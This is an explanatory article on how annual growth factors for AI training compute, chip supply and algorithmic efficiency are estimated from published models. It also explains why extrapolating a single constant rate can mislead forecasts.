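# Annual growth factors in AI forecasting: how they are estimated and why one constant rate misleads

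## What an annual growth factor measures

An annual growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by in one year. If this year's largest artificial intelligence (AI) model took four times as much computation to train as last year's, the growth factor is 4. Economists usually state growth in per cent, which suits national economies that grow by two or three per cent a year. Several quantities behind AI grow by hundreds of per cent a year, and at that rate a multiplier is easier to read and compound.

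Forecasters want an annual growth factor for the computation that goes into AI systems because it is easier to project than what those systems will be able to do in some future year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the problem into how much computing power will be available when, and how that power will translate into capabilities. They consider the supply of computing power easier to forecast, since it has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, recommended in 2024 that forecasters take growth of 4–5× a year in training computation as their baseline, then adjust for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

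### Three ways to write the same growth

The literature states growth as a yearly factor, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Call the yearly factor g. After t years the quantity is g^t times its starting value, so it has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, and therefore:

- doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g
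- OOM a year = log₁₀ g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated 5 November 2026, gives a current annual growth factor of g = 5 for the largest language models. The equivalent doubling time is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the same rate is also 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A doubling time of T months converts back to g = 2^(12/T), and a rate of r OOM a year converts back to g = 10^r.

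| Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| 2× | 12.0 | 0.30 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 | 0.40 |
| 4× | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1.00 |

Doubling times are easy to misread because halving one squares the annual growth factor. Doubling every twelve months gives a factor of 2, every six months a factor of 4, and every three months a factor of 16. Percentages are also easy to misread, since a factor of 5 is an increase of 400 per cent, not 500.

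Rounding can also change a growth factor noticeably. For one group of large models, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) lists a slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 10.3 months. Both describe the same fitted line, but the doubling time converts to 2.2× a year and the rounded slope to 2.5×.

### Why the fitting happens on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that quintuples every year looks flat until it shoots up at the right-hand edge, so readers cannot tell whether the growth was steady. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and steady multiplication appears as a straight line. If C(t) = C₀ × g^t, where g is the annual growth factor, then log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g. The slope of the line is log g, and reversing the logarithm gives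 g.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They expressed each model's date as days since the start of the series, took the natural logarithm of its training computation, and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. They then divided ln 2 by the slope to get the doubling time. For 47 frontier models (those near the largest scale of their day) between September 2010 and August 2024, the doubling time was 5.3 months (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 5.5), which is equivalent to growth of about 4.8× a year.

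Taking logarithms affects the fitted line as well as the plot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. A 10 per cent error on GPT-4 is therefore nearly seven times GPT-3's entire training compute. A least-squares line through the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the few largest models, whereas on a logarithmic scale a 10 per cent error counts the same whatever the model's size.

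An annual growth factor can also be calculated from just two models, without any fitting. Training computation rose 67-fold in the roughly 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.5× a year. Replacing GPT-4 with Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 and trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations, gives 4.3× a year. Using every model in the sample makes the result depend less on the choice of end point, but it still depends on which models are included in the sample.

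A straight-line fit returns a slope even when growth was not steady. The Epoch AI dashboard puts the growth of AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year since 2023. But performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Growth was close to the average rate in few of those months.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

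Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on real numbers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a body of data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND for the training compute of a language model, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so its 3 × 10²³ FLOP correspond to a little under 300 billion tokens. Training compute excludes the computation used to run the finished model for users.

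Algorithmic efficiency concerns how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet placed the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images in the ImageNet test. They then counted the operations needed to train later designs to the same accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which they describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or roughly 1.7× a year.

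Even with this standard, the measured gain depends on how long the original model was trained. AlexNet had come within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, according to Hernandez and Brown.

The word "algorithmic" is also a little narrow. Developers can reach the same performance with less compute through better training methods or better data, and the usual measurements count both without separating them. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the gain may come from data, which would make the name somewhat misleading.

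Effective compute combines training compute with efficiency:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

Here C(t) is the training compute in year t, and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A = 1. Suppose developers use four times as much compute as in the base year, and each operation achieves what three used to. Effective compute has then risen twelvefold. Hernandez and Brown applied the same multiplication to the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, and they had measured a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

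The caution is reasonable, because no one can measure effective compute directly. It is the compute developers would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods, so it depends on which result is chosen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats effective compute as a relative metric, and a number such as "4× effective compute" means something only with a reference model and a performance measure. The formula also assumes that the same A applies to small and large training runs, but A depends on C if a new method helps large runs more than small ones.

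### What "AI grows fivefold a year" can mean

Claims such as "AI is growing fivefold every year" appear in newspapers and company presentations. The growth could be in the inputs to AI, in how efficiently developers reach a fixed result, or in what the best systems can do. Each reading leads to a different expectation about next year.

The sentence agrees with the Epoch AI dashboard if it refers to training compute, and a reader may then infer that the largest training runs will need more chips, electricity and money. The sentence would be wrong about other inputs. According to the same dashboard, the cost of training grows 3.5× a year, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year. How something is measured can matter as much as what is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's computing capacity for AI had grown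 2.6× in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6×.

If efficiency grows 5× a year, a result that took 100 units of compute this year will take 20 next year. This mostly affects who can afford to reproduce today's systems. Published rates of efficiency growth differ widely. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of somewhat under 3× a year.

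An efficiency figure of this kind measures progress towards something that a system has already done, so it can miss the arrival of new abilities entirely. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go. Scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more, and a series that begins with AlphaGo leaves out all of that gain.

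A fivefold annual growth factor is least well supported when it is read to mean that next year's AI will be five times as capable, because capability has no natural unit. Most readers will probably still read it that way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This yearly gain cannot be converted into a growth factor because, as Globaia, which charts the index, explains, the scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores has meaning. Calling GPT-5 "15 per cent more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this basis would be like calling a 23 °C day 15 per cent hotter than a 20 °C day.

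Some measures of capability have a unit. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. O'Neill and colleagues fitted METR's data for 2019 to 2025 at a success rate of 80% and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. From this they conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", and that by 2030 AI could be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. They add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. The more basic problem is that the growth factor measures task length, and METR's data cannot show whether a system that completes three-hour tasks is three times as capable as one that completes one-hour tasks.

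The measures also disagree on whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it examined. For the fourth, which uses machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

Genewein and colleagues allow that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, capability may grow linearly, exponentially, or in some way between the two.

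### The assumption that g stays the same

To turn a measured growth factor into a forecast, the forecaster writes E(t) = E₀ × g^t and uses the same g for every future year. On a logarithmic chart, this extends a straight line through the past points. Genewein and colleagues, who estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, say openly that their ten-year figures assume the trends of the last decade will continue for another.

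Historical data partly support the assumption of a constant rate. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis compared a constant growth rate with a rate that changes partway through, a sudden jump in level, and a rate that keeps rising. For notable models from 2010 to 2024, none of the alternatives fit reliably better than a constant 4.1× a year. A constant rate fit the ten largest models at any given time less well. Their growth averaged 5.3× a year over the whole period, but Epoch AI found strong evidence of a slowdown and preferred 4.2× for the years after 2018.

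A confidence interval does not cover the risk that the growth rate will change. Epoch AI attaches a 90% interval of 4× to 6× to its figure of 5× a year for language models. That interval reflects uncertainty about the average growth rate since 2020, given the models in the sample, not about whether companies will keep finding the money, chips and power to sustain it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat it as an empirical fact that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but still consider it unclear whether compute will keep its pace through 2030. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already fallen, from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× since. Anyone who compounds a single g over ten years assumes that the growth rate of the forecast quantity will not change by a comparable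 amount in either direction.

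## Measuring the growth of compute and data

Developers of the largest models seldom publish how much computation a training run took, so outsiders must estimate most of the numbers behind a compute growth factor. They can count the operations that the model's design and training data require, or estimate how many the chips performed during training. Both methods estimate the computation needed to train the final version of a system, excluding experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives this as the usual definition of training compute.

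### Estimating one training run

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its model database. To process one token, a language model uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so the compute C needed to train on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. If the developer trains on the same text several times, D counts every pass.

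DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a convenient example. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The calculation uses active parameters because the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the subnetworks. Using the total number of parameters would overstate the compute many times over. The result covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes the later training that turned this one into a reasoning model.

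The 6ND shortcut is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, almost 40 per cent more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, because they hold over a quarter of the parameters but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

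When the model's size or data is unknown, the hardware may still give an answer:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image generator ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, Epoch AI calculates:

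C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50 per cent utilisation, the total would be 1.35 × 10²². The number format is also assumed, because OpenAI did not state it. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI reckons the unknown format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI labels each training compute estimate by how far off it might be. With 90 per cent probability, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a growth factor calculated from just two models. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply growth of 4.5× a year, but the true rate would be only 1.3× if the GPT-4 estimate is 31 times too high, or 15× if it is 31 times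 too low. Even a threefold error would change the rate to 3.0× or 6.7×.

A regression over many models is less sensitive to errors in individual estimates, because independent errors partly cancel. An error common to all the estimates, such as a utilisation rate set 20 per cent too high throughout, does not affect the slope, since it moves every point by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. Errors that grow or shrink over the years do change the slope. Estimates for recent closed models could introduce such errors, because their developers disclose little and their points are at the far end of the series.

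### Fitting the trend, and the choices behind it

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models, up from 98 in its 2022 paper. A model counts as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these estimates and used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the slope. It drew a new sample from the list of models, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The interval covers the middle 90 per cent of the resulting slopes.

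| Models included | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
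| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The first six rows come from the 2024 analysis, and the last row combines the current dashboard's figure with an interval that Epoch AI published separately. Epoch AI's summary figure of "4–5× a year" is a judgement based on several of these fits.

Growth rates estimated over a short period are very uncertain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse quote an interval of 1.5× to 11.8× a year for the period after February 2022. Over those 27 months, the lower rate would have multiplied training compute by 2.5 and the higher rate by about 260. The data are consistent with the older trend having held, as Epoch AI says, but also with a sharp slowdown or acceleration.

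The estimated growth rate depends on how a frontier model is defined. The result stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year whether the analysts took the top 5 or the top 20 models. But Epoch AI's earlier definition, which picked models well above the average size for their time, gives only 3.7× (3.4–4.0×) on the same data, and the two intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI prefers the newer definition because small models and outliers affect it less. That seems reasonable, but forecasters should know that the choice alone changes the compute projected after ten years by a factor of 36 (5.3× a year compared with 3.7×).

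The estimated growth rate also depends on the start year, because growth among the largest models slowed around 2018. *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis, covered only the faster years and found growth of more than tenfold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly on modest groups of chips, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

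The size of the slowdown depends heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that play Go. Both used exceptional amounts of compute for 2017. Including them lowers the estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because the later period then starts from a higher point. Epoch AI excluded them as atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That argument is perhaps weaker now that developers also train reasoning models on many of the models' own attempts at problems.

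The choice of sample can exaggerate growth. Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year, but that figure includes a period when they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other areas of AI. After they caught up, around the time of GPT-3, growth among the largest language models fell to about 5× a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5× rate would be wrongly assuming that the catch-up was still under way.

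Epoch AI also checked how well someone could have predicted GPT-4's training compute from GPT-3's. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release, and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of the estimated 2 × 10²⁵. But the 4–5× rates were estimated from data that include GPT-4, so the agreement overstates how predictable its compute was. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the largest. Those rates would have predicted between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure was probably in that range, but after less than three years of growth the high prediction is almost nine times the low one.

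### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

In the hardware formula, compute is the product of the number of chips, training time, chip speed and utilisation, so its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each component, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year (80% interval 1.50–1.91×), training time 1.53× (1.37–1.71×) and the speed of each chip 1.41× (1.36–1.48×).

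The product of these is 3.6×, a little less than the 4.2× measured directly. The two differ because developers do not report all three components for every model. For the models where all three are known, the product grew 4.3× a year. Because growth factors multiply, each component's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its growth factor. More chips account for about 40 per cent, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have grown 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable data and Epoch AI left it out.

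Chip speed grows less smoothly than the other components because it jumps with each new generation. Starting the series in 2017 instead of 2018 raises its estimated growth from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. Some of the gain comes from using shorter number formats. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so when developers switched to 16-bit, which chips process faster, their measured training compute rose even on the same hardware.

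The growth in chip numbers and chip speed implies that the computing power behind a single run grew 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4× a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate in a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled annually. Training compute could grow faster than the machines' performance because developers also ran them for longer.

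Epoch AI estimates that training time for the five largest language models at any time since 2020 has grown 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3–1.5×), based on 38 models. Training time may be the first component of training compute to stop growing, because beyond some length a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods than to plan a longer run.

On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5× a year and its training compute 5× a year, so each year a dollar has bought about 1.4 times (5 ÷ 3.5) as much training compute as the year before. This is fairly close to the 1.49× growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023, although the periods differ.

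### Chips sold, company spending and inference capacity

Training compute is only one of the series that people call "AI compute". The others measure different things, and several grow at about half the rate.

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model runs | since 2020 | 5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
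| Total computing capacity of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to 2026 | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | reported November 2026 | 3× |
| OpenAI's available computing power | 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| World capacity for running AI agents | one year, reported November 2026 | 4.6× |
| World capacity in 8-bit operations | one year, reported November 2026 | 2.6× |

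Chipmakers do not publish how much computing power they sell, so analysts infer it from revenue and prices. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Computing power grew by more than this 3.4× because buyers moved to a better chip. Epoch AI's sales table lists an A100 at $12,000 and its successor, the H100, at $25,000, with about three times the computing power. A dollar spent on H100s therefore bought about one and a half times as much computing power as a dollar spent on A100s.

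In the same table, the Nvidia and Google rows add up to the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a 5.9× increase during the surge of 2023. Growth has since been about 2.5× a year, so a forecaster who extended the 2023 rate in early 2024 would have greatly overestimated later growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

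Quarterly chip sales are a flow and the chips in existence are a stock, so the two can grow at different rates for years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s. The stock tripled that year, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. These figures imply that about 13 million were added in 2025 and about 5 million in 2024, so the stock was under 2 million at the end of 2023 and nearly quadrupled in 2024. If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, the stock will grow 2.7×. A stock that starts small at first grows by a larger factor than its annual additions do, then slows towards their rate. An average such as "3.3× a year since 2022" therefore probably overstates the current rate.

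Individual companies can grow faster than the whole industry while they are still a small part of it. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because power use tripled each year and chips became more efficient, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled annually, Epoch AI estimates, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. That was still only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute.

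Spending on compute grows more slowly than compute itself, because a dollar buys more computation each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If the prices Anthropic paid fell in line with the market, its computing power grew by more than 4× a year.

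A company's added computing power does not all have to go into larger training runs. Companies also need chips to serve users and try out ideas, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments. A company can therefore quadruple its computing power without quadrupling its largest run, or enlarge that run by shifting compute from other uses.

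Capacity to run models is harder to measure in FLOP. A model writing an answer has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, and large models must also pass data between chips, so arithmetic speed often isn't the limit. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for both memory and communication between chips, which is why the table shows growth of 4.6× for running AI agents but 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic. The 4.6× figure is better for forecasting how many AI agents could be running in 2028, although one year of growth is weak evidence for a trend. It doesn't apply to forecasts of how large a model anyone can train.

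After three years, a series that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year reaches about 16 times its starting value, and one that grows by a factor of 5 a year reaches 125 times.

### GPT-5 and the missing estimates for 2026

Until 2025, each new GPT model took far more compute than the last. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models and estimated that their training compute had grown 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4.0× to 62.6×. If the earlier pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in Transformer, an AI news publication. Instead, it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

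Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI using a smaller model and focusing on scaling up post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. GPT-4.5 had instead used a very large pretraining run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told *Transformer* he believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

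The effect of GPT-5's smaller training run on an estimated growth factor depends on which models the series includes. A line through successive GPT models would bend downwards at GPT-5, but a series of record-setting runs would exclude it because it set no record. The smaller run also weakens the case for inferring capability from training compute, because OpenAI chose it expecting a better product.

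The larger problem is that data become scarce soon afterwards. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The dashboard is dated November 2026, but its line also seems to reflect growth only up to about the end of 2025. According to the dashboard, compute among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5× a year.

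The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew 5× a year from then, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have no public compute estimates, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them came close. The 5× rate for 2026 is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

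Analysts can estimate a closed model's compute from its benchmark results, as Epoch AI does for some models. They fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then read off the compute that matches the closed model's scores. But a newer model may score higher because of better methods, in which case a curve fitted to older models would overestimate its compute. A forecaster who later multiplied by algorithmic efficiency would then count the same gain twice. Epoch AI limits the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it marks these estimates so that others can exclude them.

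### Why dataset growth is not a separate factor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 5× annual growth in compute, to get 12.5× for AI inputs as a whole, would count data twice, because training compute already depends on the size of the dataset.

Multiplying the growth factor of compute by that of data counts the tokens twice. Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so its growth factor already includes the growth in tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next year it doubles the parameters and uses 2.5 times as many tokens. The new run has 200 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, and takes 6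 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much. Multiplying by 2.5 again would overstate the new run's compute by the amount needed to train on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

Over ten years the repeated error would inflate a projection about 9,500-fold.

The hardware formula includes tokens indirectly. Processing more text takes more chips, more time or faster chips, so dataset growth is one reason those components grew. The two formulas split the same total differently, and a forecaster has to choose one of them.

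Dataset growth is still useful for estimating growth in parameters and how soon developers might run short of human-written text. Dividing the annual growth factor for compute, 5, by the one for data, 2.5, suggests that the number of active parameters has roughly doubled each year, though the two figures come from different samples of models. The second estimate should use the size of the dataset, which can differ from D in the formula. Training on the same text four times, for example, quadruples D and the compute but adds no new tokens to the dataset.

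Better data, as opposed to more data, already counts towards algorithmic efficiency.

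## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from published models

Analysts can count chips and tokens, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well. Such pairs are hard to find because newer models usually use more compute and perform better. An estimate therefore depends on how much improvement the analyst thinks the extra compute would have produced on its own.

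Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could accelerate itself and found that the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty in the result than all other inputs combined.

### Retraining models to a fixed score

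The most direct method is to train old and new models and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of about a dozen image classifiers, trained them largely with the recommended settings, and noted how many passes through the data each needed to match AlexNet. The compute for each model was then:

operations per image × images per pass × passes needed to match AlexNet

The 44-fold efficiency gain measured between 2012 and 2019 came from fewer passes through the training data and fewer operations per pass. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient design, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations in each. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes but more than two and a half times as many operations in each, so its overall gain was only 4.3-fold.

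Minor details of the training set-up strongly affected the measured efficiency. Many of the newer models first matched AlexNet on the 31st pass through the training data, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth of its previous value. Hernandez and Brown replaced this sudden cut with a gradual one, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2–4 but hardly changed the models' final accuracy.

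They also collected comparisons for other tasks. The table gives their figures, with the doubling times converted into yearly factors.

| Older and newer system | Task | Gain | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, EfficientNet | Image classification | 44× | 7 years | 16 months | 1.7× |
| ResNet, EfficientNet | Image classification, higher accuracy | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 1.6× |
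| Seq2Seq, Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 4× |
| GNMT, Transformer | Translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| OpenAI Five, OpenAI Rerun | Dota 2 (video game) | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | about 25,000× |

The two results for image classification are close, which suggests that the target accuracy mattered little there. Results differ much more between tasks. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and are mostly the work of single research groups, so they are a different kind of measurement from the progress of a whole field. For example, the yearly factor for Dota is valid only if OpenAI could have repeated a fivefold improvement every two months.

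Retraining gives the most trustworthy compute figures because the researchers count the operations themselves. It probably understates the efficiency gain at AlexNet's level of accuracy, since designers tuned the later models for final accuracy rather than for reaching an old score quickly. Retraining is hard to use today mainly because outsiders have neither the training recipes of the leading language models nor the money to run them, so later studies have mostly relied on results that developers had already published.

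### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study of language models, started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its size and training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the formula to results.

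To add algorithmic progress, they treated each parameter and each token as worth more in later years:

N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are yearly rates of improvement. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with N_eff and D_eff gives a formula that covers models of different sizes and dates. Because training compute is about 6ND, better software multiplies effective compute by e^(p + q) each year.

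The researchers gathered more than 400 language models with results on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established text benchmarks. About 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, had the necessary data on loss, publication date, parameter count and dataset size. The main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

Their preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to growth of 2.7× a year (1.8–6.3×), which later authors usually round to 3×.

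That interval assumes the equation has the right form. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of it, leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it. Several versions did almost equally well. Pooling the ten best barely changed the central estimate, which was 7.8 months, but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256× to 1.6× a year.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, gives its 95% interval as 1.5–64× a year in a February 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI's newsletter. Recalculating with updated data widened the interval but left the central estimate at about 3×. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, had also found a bug in the code, but correcting it made little difference.

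The upper end moved much further than the lower end, from 6.3× to 64×. The estimated efficiency gain depends on how quickly loss falls with time divided by how quickly it falls with scale, so it can become very large if the data are compatible with scale having only a small effect. They often are, because developers adopted better methods and larger models at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression.

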